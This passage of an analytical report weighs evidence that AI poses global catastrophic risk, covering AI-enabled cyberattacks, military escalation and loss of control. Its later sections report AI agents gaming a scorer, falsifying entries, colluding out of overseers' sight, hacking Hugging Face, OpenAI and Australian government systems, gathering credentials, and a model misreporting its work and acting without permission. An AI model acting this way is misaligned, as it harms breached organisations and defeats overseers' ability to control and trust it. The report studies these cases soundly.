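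The record is also about extinction, which is a much higher threshold than 10 million deaths. Humanity survived the 1918 influenza, which killed more than 10 million people. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so most of our species' history contains no information about whether a modern economy could withstand a major shock. Our survival is good evidence that natural hazards rarely kill everyone, but it is weak evidence about how often they could kill 10 million people today, and even weaker evidence about synthetic biology or AI.

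### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A record of survival also calls for caution because nobody can look back on their own extinction. Anyone who examines the past will find that their species has survived, however dangerous its history was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes people underestimate the risk of the most destructive events.

Suppose 100 planets like the Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption, and intelligent life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. Fifty planets have no eruption, and intelligent life survives one on five others. Of the 55 planets that still have inhabitants, only five, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9 per cent as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches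 zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history should give us "no confidence" in estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this argument overlooks that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that deadly events are rare. This evidence lowers the estimate of their frequency by as much as the missing disasters should raise it, so the observed frequency is a fair guide. Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and could have seen its inhabitants die out. The Martian and the people on Earth know the same facts about past eruptions, so they should reach the same estimate.

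Adding a second group of 100 planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10 per cent, helps to show why. Ninety of these stay quiet, and one of the other ten survives an eruption. Someone who finds no eruption in the geological record must live on one of the 50 quiet planets in the dangerous group or one of the 90 in the safer group, so the chance that they live in the safer group is 64 per cent. An outside observer looking at a random quiet planet would get the same answer. Someone who took their own existence for granted would instead compare the share of surviving planets that stayed quiet in each group, 50 out of 55 and 90 out of 91, and would put the chance at only 52 per cent.

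The dispute is therefore about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Ignoring it seems odd, though Thomas expects some of the assumptions behind counting it to remain controversial. The practical difference may be small. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected for the bias in their simplest model, their upper bounds changed by less than a factor of two. The bias became severe only if intelligent observers needed a very long and almost fixed time to develop, which they considered implausible.

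The observer effect hardly arises for a list of global catastrophic challenges, because a disaster that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8 per cent of humanity alive to record it. The effect could hide past extinctions, but it cannot explain why nobody has seen AI or an engineered disease kill 10 million people.

### The argument from decades without dangerous AI

A sceptical argument about AI depends on this kind of missing evidence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) responds to two publications from the same year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both draw on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could build an improved successor, which could build a still better one, until machines were far more intelligent than humans. If the machines' goals conflicted with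 ours, the result could be fatal.

Sixty years later, El Louadi argues, nobody has observed any of the steps. No AI system has kept improving itself without human help, shown strategic awareness of its own, or become so badly misaligned that people could not correct it. The paper offers several pieces of evidence:

- Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for one or two rounds and then levelled off.
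- Human researchers came up with every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025.
- Performance rose smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden acceleration.
- Annual research spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on the MMLU exam questions fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

El Louadi concludes that this long absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term existential catastrophe. El Louadi is right that missing evidence can count as evidence, and that people who fear AI cannot dismiss it with a slogan. But the size of the update depends on what Good's theory predicted for those years.

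The process Good described can begin only once a machine is better than human engineers at designing AI, and no computer of 1975 or 1995 came close. Most of the past sixty years would have passed without such a catastrophe whether or not he was right. That period has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is almost no evidence either way.

Only the last few years can provide much evidence, and how much depends on when a believer expected visible signs. Suppose a believer gave an 80 per cent chance that sustained self-improvement would be visible by November 2025, while a sceptic gave no chance. Its absence would lower the probability of the believer's theory from 50 per cent to 17 per cent. If the believer had given it only a 20 per cent chance, the theory's probability would fall to 44 per cent. *AI 2027* is closer to the second case because, by El Louadi's own account, it forecast that superhuman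 AI was likely by 2027, not 2025.

The supporting evidence is also less decisive than it looks. No model can score above 100 per cent on MMLU, so annual gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. An ability can also improve steadily and still pass the point at which it becomes hazardous. El Louadi contrasts the phenomena that have not appeared with harms already visible, such as job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. Those harms may deserve more attention than they get, but they would be about as likely whether or not future AI escaped human control.

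Even if the argument were flawless, it would cover only one route to catastrophe, in which an AI system redesigns itself. A system could help someone make a weapon or mislead a military commander without doing that. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration.

Anyone who uses the argument now must also check its factual premise against the evidence available in 2026. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions controlled experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail or tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. On self-improvement, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people.

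### Untested, not found, and found but weak

"There is no evidence" can mean that nobody has looked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a concern that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) might collude or all fail in the same way when they interact, but describes the empirical evidence on this as limited. It also warns that some faults may appear only in real use, so tests before release would miss them. When nobody has run a suitable test, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the lack of findings gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate of risk.

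It can also mean that researchers looked and found nothing. This is evidence, but only as good as the test, and testing AI poses an unusual difficulty because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, models can now often detect when they are being tested. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 20 per cent of the time. If a model is initially thought to have a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, a clean result lowers that chance to 20 per cent. If dangerous models recognise half of the tests and behave well during them, a clean result lowers it only to 43 per cent. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises it once will probably do so again.

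Navaie suggests that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. This would be true only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. If deceptive models passed 99 per cent of the time and honest ones, which make clumsy mistakes, passed 90 per cent, a pass would raise the probability of deception from 50 to 52 per cent. But a failure would then be evidence of honesty. Few people who worry about deceptive AI would accept that, so it is usually better to treat a pass as weak reassurance.

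Other kinds of evidence can strengthen a negative result. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the stealth and situational awareness it would need to deceive people. The reviewers object that the company relied almost entirely on tests of behaviour. They point out that engineers in other fields combine tests with formal analysis, experience from real use and independent assessment to support a claim that a dangerous failure is absent. A flaw in one method is less likely to affect all of them.

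Finally, researchers may have found something, but in a study too weak to settle the matter. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered the whole ability, and would hold outside the laboratory. Overall they judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence and not a probability. The individual results varied:

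- **Found but weak.** Several experiments showed strategic deception, but under artificial conditions, so the models may only have been imitating patterns in their training data.
- **Conflicting.** Of two studies on whether AI can copy itself and keep running without help, one pointed towards the ability and the other against it.
- **Evidence against.** The most rigorous study of whether models understand their own situation found against it, although more generous grading could have reversed the overall verdict.

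Weak findings are still evidence, but combining several does not always make the evidence much stronger. Seven independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together raise a 50 per cent belief to 94 per cent. If all seven came from similarly artificial experiments, one flaw could undermine them all, and the combined ratio might be little more than 1.5. The selection of studies also matters, because Uuk and colleagues chose theirs partly for their influence and acknowledge that striking positive results attract more attention than failures to find anything.

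Strong evidence of some AI abilities may never be available in advance. Nobody could responsibly release a dangerous AI system onto the internet to see whether it could spread and resist removal, so researchers have to use restricted settings, which critics can reasonably call unrealistic. A convincing real-world demonstration is therefore almost as likely to be missing if the ability exists as if it doesn't, and sceptics should not treat its absence as evidence that AI is safe.

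## Testing AI as a tool for cyberattack and war

Criminals and spies have used AI to attack real governments and companies, which no responsible researcher could do, and investigators have published some of the results. Armed forces also use AI in operations, but they keep most of what they learn secret, so the evidence on cyberattack is much better than the evidence on war. In both cases people use AI deliberately, which is a separate danger from AI agents acting without authorisation.

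### Which steps of a cyberattack AI performs

To steal data, an attacker has to choose a target, survey its network, find a weakness, build a way to exploit it, break in, collect passwords that open further systems, and copy whatever is valuable. In mid-2025 AI still seemed to help only modestly with this work. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes a meeting that July at which about fifty experts broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals earned plenty from stolen passwords and old software flaws, so they had little reason to change their methods.

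Two months later, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a network to breaking in, and decided what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

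The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) describes a Google study which found that by November 2026 AI agents were carrying out whole stages of live attacks. In at least one case they turned a newly released software fix into a working attack without human help. The same month, the FBI warned about an AI hacking tool that criminals had been using since August against targets including banks, governments, energy firms and hospitals. But the basic methods had not changed, and the tools left traces that made them easier to spot. NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* quotes Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official,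 who thinks AI is still not a better hacker than the best human.

People disagree about whether any attack has been fully autonomous. As of September 2026, Google had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used on real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. The tracking site *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 25 attacks since 2023 that AI ran on its own. The difference may partly depend on whether writing the initial instructions counts as human involvement. In Google's September example, a person wrote the instructions, and the software then collected thousands of logins in under six hours.

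The same site lists 80 reported attacks involving AI in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. These are counts of published reports, so some of the increase may come from investigators paying more attention. Two or more independent publishers reported only 57 of the 289 cases since 2023.

### What the attackers took

The largest theft by number of records was in Mexico. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that, according to the Israeli security company Gambit Security, someone stole 150 gigabytes of government data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. The number of records exceeds Mexico's population of about 130 million partly because they cover organisations as well as people, according to Mexico Business News' *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government*. The victims included the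 federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and three state governments. Claims Journal describes one unknown user active for about a month, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group that breached nine agencies over two and a half months.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse. The table shows some of them alongside the two earlier campaigns.

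| Attackers | Targets | What they took |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 organisations, with a handful of successes | Login details and internal data |
| Unknown attacker or attackers, Mexico | Nine government agencies | 150 gigabytes, including data on 195 million taxpayer records |
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Hundreds of gigabytes, including over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
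| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software firms, an airline, an energy company and others | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data from one company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

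The activist and the undergraduates are perhaps the most worrying cases. Anthropic thinks that campaigns like theirs would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is strong evidence that AI made these attackers more capable, although Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and did not run a controlled comparison.

Few of these losses have a dollar figure. One Russian-speaking criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for a single victim's data, which is at most one four-millionth of the $10 trillion threshold. At a hypothetical $100 each, putting right the 195 million Mexican records would cost $19.5 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of the threshold.

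### How fast the ability is growing and spreading

None of the attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used the company's strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others gained similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) checked the company's claims by combining about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

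Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 major organisations was 262 per cent above their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations were also searching much harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with other AI tools.

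Restricting a model delays wider access to its abilities for only a limited time, because other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that these were six to seven months behind the leading models in cyber ability in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had found a lag of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that safeguards barely hindered its testers, and that nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

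These tests probably overstate what the models could do against a well-protected target, because the institute's simulated networks have no defenders trying to stop the attack. Still, one result is directly relevant to physical damage. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed an attack on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. Every other model failed each time.

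### What would have to fail for a global catastrophe

The most expensive known cyberattack, NotPetya, did not involve AI. Russian military hackers released it in 2017 to attack Ukraine, but it spread through multinational companies and did more than $10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. An AI-enabled attack would have to do a thousand times as much damage to reach $10 trillion, which is roughly the world's economic output for a month. The attackers would have to stop the entire world economy for about a month, or a tenth of it for about ten months.

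Stolen data cannot kill 10 million people, but the loss of electricity, clean water and food deliveries could. Several things would have to go wrong together:

- attackers would have to break into essential services in many countries at about the same time;
- they would have to get past the office computers and control the physical equipment;
- workers would have to be unable to run that equipment by hand;
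- repairs would have to take weeks or months, so that stores of food, fuel and medicine ran out;
- less affected countries would have to be unable to send enough help.

There is some evidence that attackers using AI can break into infrastructure. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the country's first five confirmed attacks with AI agents succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals claimed they could control the current in electric-car chargers in people's homes. Neither case shows that attackers could keep a country without power. When hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand.

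Harm can spread worldwide through shared software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals on several continents. Most of the organisations recovered within days, but an attacker would try to prevent recovery, for example by destroying backups.

The best reason to take AI seriously here is that it could weaken the defence countries get from using many different kinds of equipment. Attackers have needed a team of specialists for each kind. If AI can do the specialists' work cheaply, one group could attack hundreds of different systems at once, and the links in the chain would be less independent than they look. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, though a power company may take much longer to install a fix than an attacker takes to exploit the flaw.

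AI-enabled cyberattacks meet the criterion of geographical reach and probably that of global collaboration. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren interprets the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep AI's offensive abilities out of malicious hands. The attacks do not yet meet the criteria of severity and scale, because there is no sound basis for putting the chance of 10 million deaths, or of $10 trillion in damage, above 1 per cent per decade.

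### The Belfer Center's study of an AI-enabled terrorist attack

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" in which researchers imagined that AI had made a major terrorist attack possible and worked out how it came about. Co-author Stephen Casper says in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that "something's eventually going to happen", and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, if not already.

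The researchers expect the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Casper says that removing an open-weight model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that people have already shared about 15,000 models altered this way on one website. He considers a closed model with every available safeguard very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly secure.

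The study counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold taken from the American state laws. Fifty deaths is 1/200,000 of the number needed for global scale, and the NotPetya cyberattack did ten times the required damage without AI.

A rough calculation shows how little the forecast reveals about global catastrophe. Suppose that one attack with 50 deaths is certain in the next decade, and that each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack three to five times less likely. The chance of 10 million deaths would then be between 0.02 and 0.3 per cent, which is below the minimum. With ten such attacks it would be between about 0.2 and 3 per cent, on both sides of it. Even this is generous to the threat, because a bomb or a chemical cannot spread from person to person. (Biological weapons can, so they need a separate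 test.)

Terrorists may also be slow to adopt AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, and that groups often prefer simple methods because these are dependable. Broekaret and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's use of AI for the Hudson Institute, conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but makes the more likely ones only moderately worse.

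### How AI could push a crisis towards war

Military decision-support systems analyse intelligence, such as satellite and drone images, and recommend actions to a commander, who still makes the decision. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that several countries already use them in military missions. Supporters hope for faster decisions, more accurate targeting and fewer casualties.

The danger arises when an AI system is used in a situation unlike its training data. Suppose it misclassifies a rival's unusual exercise as preparation for an attack and recommends moving missiles into position. The rival's system detects the missiles and recommends the same. Each commander has good reason to act quickly, because waiting might mean losing forces on the ground. The two countries could then enter a war neither wanted, even though a few hours of checking might have revealed the mistake.

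Misplaced trust can make this worse, especially with warnings of nuclear attack. Imagine a system that detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, then

P(real attack, given an alarm) ≈ 0.00000099 ÷ (0.00000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 1 per cent

So 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, even though officers might reasonably call the system extremely accurate. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. An officer who has been told that the machine is nearly always right may find it harder to question a warning.

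A more accurate warning system could increase the danger. If AI halved the number of false alarms but made officers ten times as likely to believe each one, they would act on five times as many false alarms as before.

The Global Challenges Foundation considers AI in nuclear command and control the most serious long-term risk in this field. Command and control covers the sensors, communications and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. Besides false alarms, the foundation worries that AI would give hackers new ways into these systems. AI could also weaken deterrence, which depends on each country's confidence that it could strike back after being attacked. If AI helped one country find another's hidden submarines or mobile launchers, the second country might fire its missiles in a crisis before it lost them.

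### Facts, simulations and arguments about military AI

Most public facts about deployment concern conventional warfare. For nuclear forces, the foundation describes what integration "could" do and gives no example of a conflict that escalated because of a decision-support system. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement still allows AI in the warning and intelligence systems that inform that decision. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, likewise present AI's growing role in decisions to go to war as a prospect.

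Simulations suggest that language models can be poor advisers. In a 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. But those models are now very old, and they acted alone, so the experiment did not test whether a trained officer makes worse decisions with an AI adviser than without one.

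The rest of the case is argument. Some of it goes too far, such as the foundation's claim that the speed of AI is already making human judgement "increasingly peripheral" to conflict. Other parts rest on well-understood weaknesses of both machines and people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with over 300 people, organises the problem with a formula:

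risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

AI might increase all three factors by making attackers more capable, making systems harder to understand and leaving less time to respond. If each factor rose by a hypothetical 20 per cent, the risk would rise by 73 per cent. AI could also reduce the risk by improving warning or defence.

The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes three views of AI: an overhyped "mirage", a powerful but "normal" technology, and a path to autonomous systems that people may not be able to control. AI could escalate a conflict even if the "mirage" view is correct, because commanders who believed the hype would trust an unreliable system.

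### How small an increase in the risk of war would matter

Nuclear war easily meets the criteria of severity, scale and geographical reach. Preventing it also requires global collaboration, because no country can control how its rivals use AI. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, and 165 voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in November 2024, but neither is binding. How much AI adds to the probability of nuclear war remains an open question.

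It would not have to add much. For a war that killed two billion people, the rough minimum of 100,000 expected deaths per decade requires an increase of only

100,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 0.00005

or one in 20,000 per decade. If the chance of such a war would otherwise be 1 per cent per decade, AI would only have to raise it to 1.005 per cent. For a smaller nuclear war that killed 50 million, the increase would have to be 0.2 percentage points.

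The criterion for a global catastrophic challenge is so loose that almost anything that makes nuclear war slightly more likely, such as a reckless president, could qualify. AI should have its own entry because it also needs its own remedies, such as tests of how officers respond to AI advice and rules that give them time to question it.

Nobody has measured whether AI raises the risk overall. The evidence is thin, but an increase seems more likely than not for now, because competition encourages armed forces to adopt systems before testing them properly, and secrecy makes it hard for rivals to know what those systems will do.

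### Verdict on cyberattack and war

| Reading | AI-enabled cyberattack | AI in military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | No | No |
| Present capacity | Not shown | Yes, as a risk amplifier, with low confidence |
| Foreseeable capacity | Possible, but the evidence is too thin for a yes | Yes, as a risk amplifier, with moderate confidence |

AI-enabled cyberattack is a serious international problem but not yet a global catastrophic challenge of its own, though it could contribute to one. For instance, an intrusion into a nuclear warning system might look like the first move of an attack. The added risk would count as part of the risk of war.

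The verdict on cyberattack would change if attackers used AI to shut down power or water in several countries for weeks, despite workers' efforts to run the systems by hand. An exercise in which AI agents repeatedly took control of real, well-defended equipment of several makes would also count as evidence for changing it. If losses hardly rose in the year or two after open-weight models matched Mythos Preview, that would be good evidence that defences were keeping up.

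For war, the most useful evidence would come from controlled trials in which experienced officers handled simulated crises with and without AI advice. If officers with AI advice escalated more often, that would strengthen the case that AI qualifies as a global catastrophic challenge. If they recognised more false alarms, AI might no longer qualify. A documented near miss that began with an AI recommendation would be strong evidence of the danger, but the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety, because governments would probably keep such an incident secret.

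## Testing AI that acts outside human control

When people use AI to attack others, governments can at least try to deter or arrest them. They can do neither if an AI system does the damage itself, against the wishes of the people who built it. Researchers call this loss of control, and it is the danger behind most warnings of an AI takeover. The chain leading to a global catastrophe would have five links:

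1. **Ability.** Somebody builds AI systems that can carry out long and difficult plans with little help.
2. **Goals.** The systems pursue goals that differ from what people intended.
3. **Opportunity.** They gain access to computers, money or machinery that they could use to do damage.
4. **Failure to stop them.** Developers, other companies and governments do not notice in time, or cannot shut the systems down.
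5. **Global harm.** The systems kill at least 10 million people on several continents.

A "goal" here means only a result that a system's behaviour tends towards. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, though nobody thinks it cares about winning. An AI system could therefore have dangerous goals without being conscious or malicious.

### How much AI can do without help

The evaluation group METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), published in November, reports that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they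 would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of all 27-hour tasks. It would complete a plan with ten steps of that length about once in 1,000 attempts, unless it could notice its failures and try again. METR has also had to keep writing longer tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, which is too short to test the newest models properly.

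The tasks are mostly in software, and many have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, and warns that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises people for sharing METR's results as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That is a good objection to forecasts about jobs, but it matters less for loss of control, which could involve breaking into computers. That is software work, though loss of control could also involve persuading officials or running a power station, which are not.

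AI also does a growing share of AI research, though Anthropic's AI still needed human engineers to design its successor. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, describes a paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warn that automated AI research may be imminent and could lead to loss of control. AI's abilities might then improve faster than people could test them. Public data on how much AI research is already automated are patchy.

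### What models learn to aim for

Developers teach models many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a substitute for what people want. For example, a model graded on whether its program passes certain tests may learn to pass them without making the program work.

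A model that aims for high scores is hard to tell apart from one that aims to do what its developers intended, because both behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise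 to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The grader's influence is the difference between the copies:

influence = promises broken if the grader rewards completion − promises broken if it rewards honesty

This difference was 40 − 24 = 16 percentage points for the early version and 87 − 9 = 78 points for the late version. The researchers found a similar trend in trivial choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users or company leaders. The results changed much less during training when the documents described a disagreement that did not involve the grader.

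The method seems reasonably sound. Højmark and colleagues first tried it on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or company leaders, and on short programming tasks it identified the right one each time. But o3 is now an old model, and the late version's 78 points came from one kind of coding task. The strength of the trend varied between tests, and the researchers could not rule out that something else in the invented documents had influenced the models. They also did not test the finished product, which had gone through safety training.

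A model that follows its grader is not necessarily trying to seize power. The late version became far more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so such a model might behave very well under good supervision. The danger comes when the grader makes mistakes, when there is no grader, or when the model can take over the grading.

Supervision is also harder because models can often tell when they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that this had become more common, and that models were also exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often. The experts still thought that the systems of early 2026 were not yet capable enough for a serious loss of control. Højmark and colleagues describe a case where a later model, GPT-5.5, recognised that a choice between the grader and the user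 was a test, and sided with the user.

Some of the problems have also affected models close to release. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. According to thezvi, who quotes the Wall Street Journal, the company's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. This is better evidence than an artificial experiment, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to want the model to pass.

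### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately and without internet access. Some of their tasks were impossible because the flaw they had to use could not do what the test required. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

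The discussions began when an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages for the other agents. Over the next few days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

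OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, and described the agents as "hyperfocused" on this narrow aim (OpenAI, 2026). The outside investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce correct answers, but expected an automated scorer to check their methods as well. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

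The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied private test data into a public dataset. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data, and neither company reported any physical harm.

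The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unauthorised. One hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, says in a summary published under the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. But they put a lot of work into hiding their cheating from the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small falsified entries.

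Perhaps the most worrying finding is that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and credentials for the group. Researchers have long predicted that AI systems with very different goals would find the same things useful, such as resources and access to computers. The agents' behaviour is a small but real example, although they were all trying to pass the same test.

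The outside investigation had limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI did not pay METR for the work, and the investigators stand by their conclusions.

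### Government websites and the September pause

Because of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' earlier activity and found more cases. In June, an experimental model was assigned to research government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model broke into a non-public part of a service that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files and credentials, but no individual patient records. AI agents also queried the systems of three other agencies, though at least some of the information they collected was already public.

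The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI discovered the breaches in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until September, and then only through a general email address. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and a senior executive apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry. By then the company had reported a sixth Australian government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic told the same inquiry that its review had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

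OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the Hugging Face attack is still the most severe case OpenAI has found.

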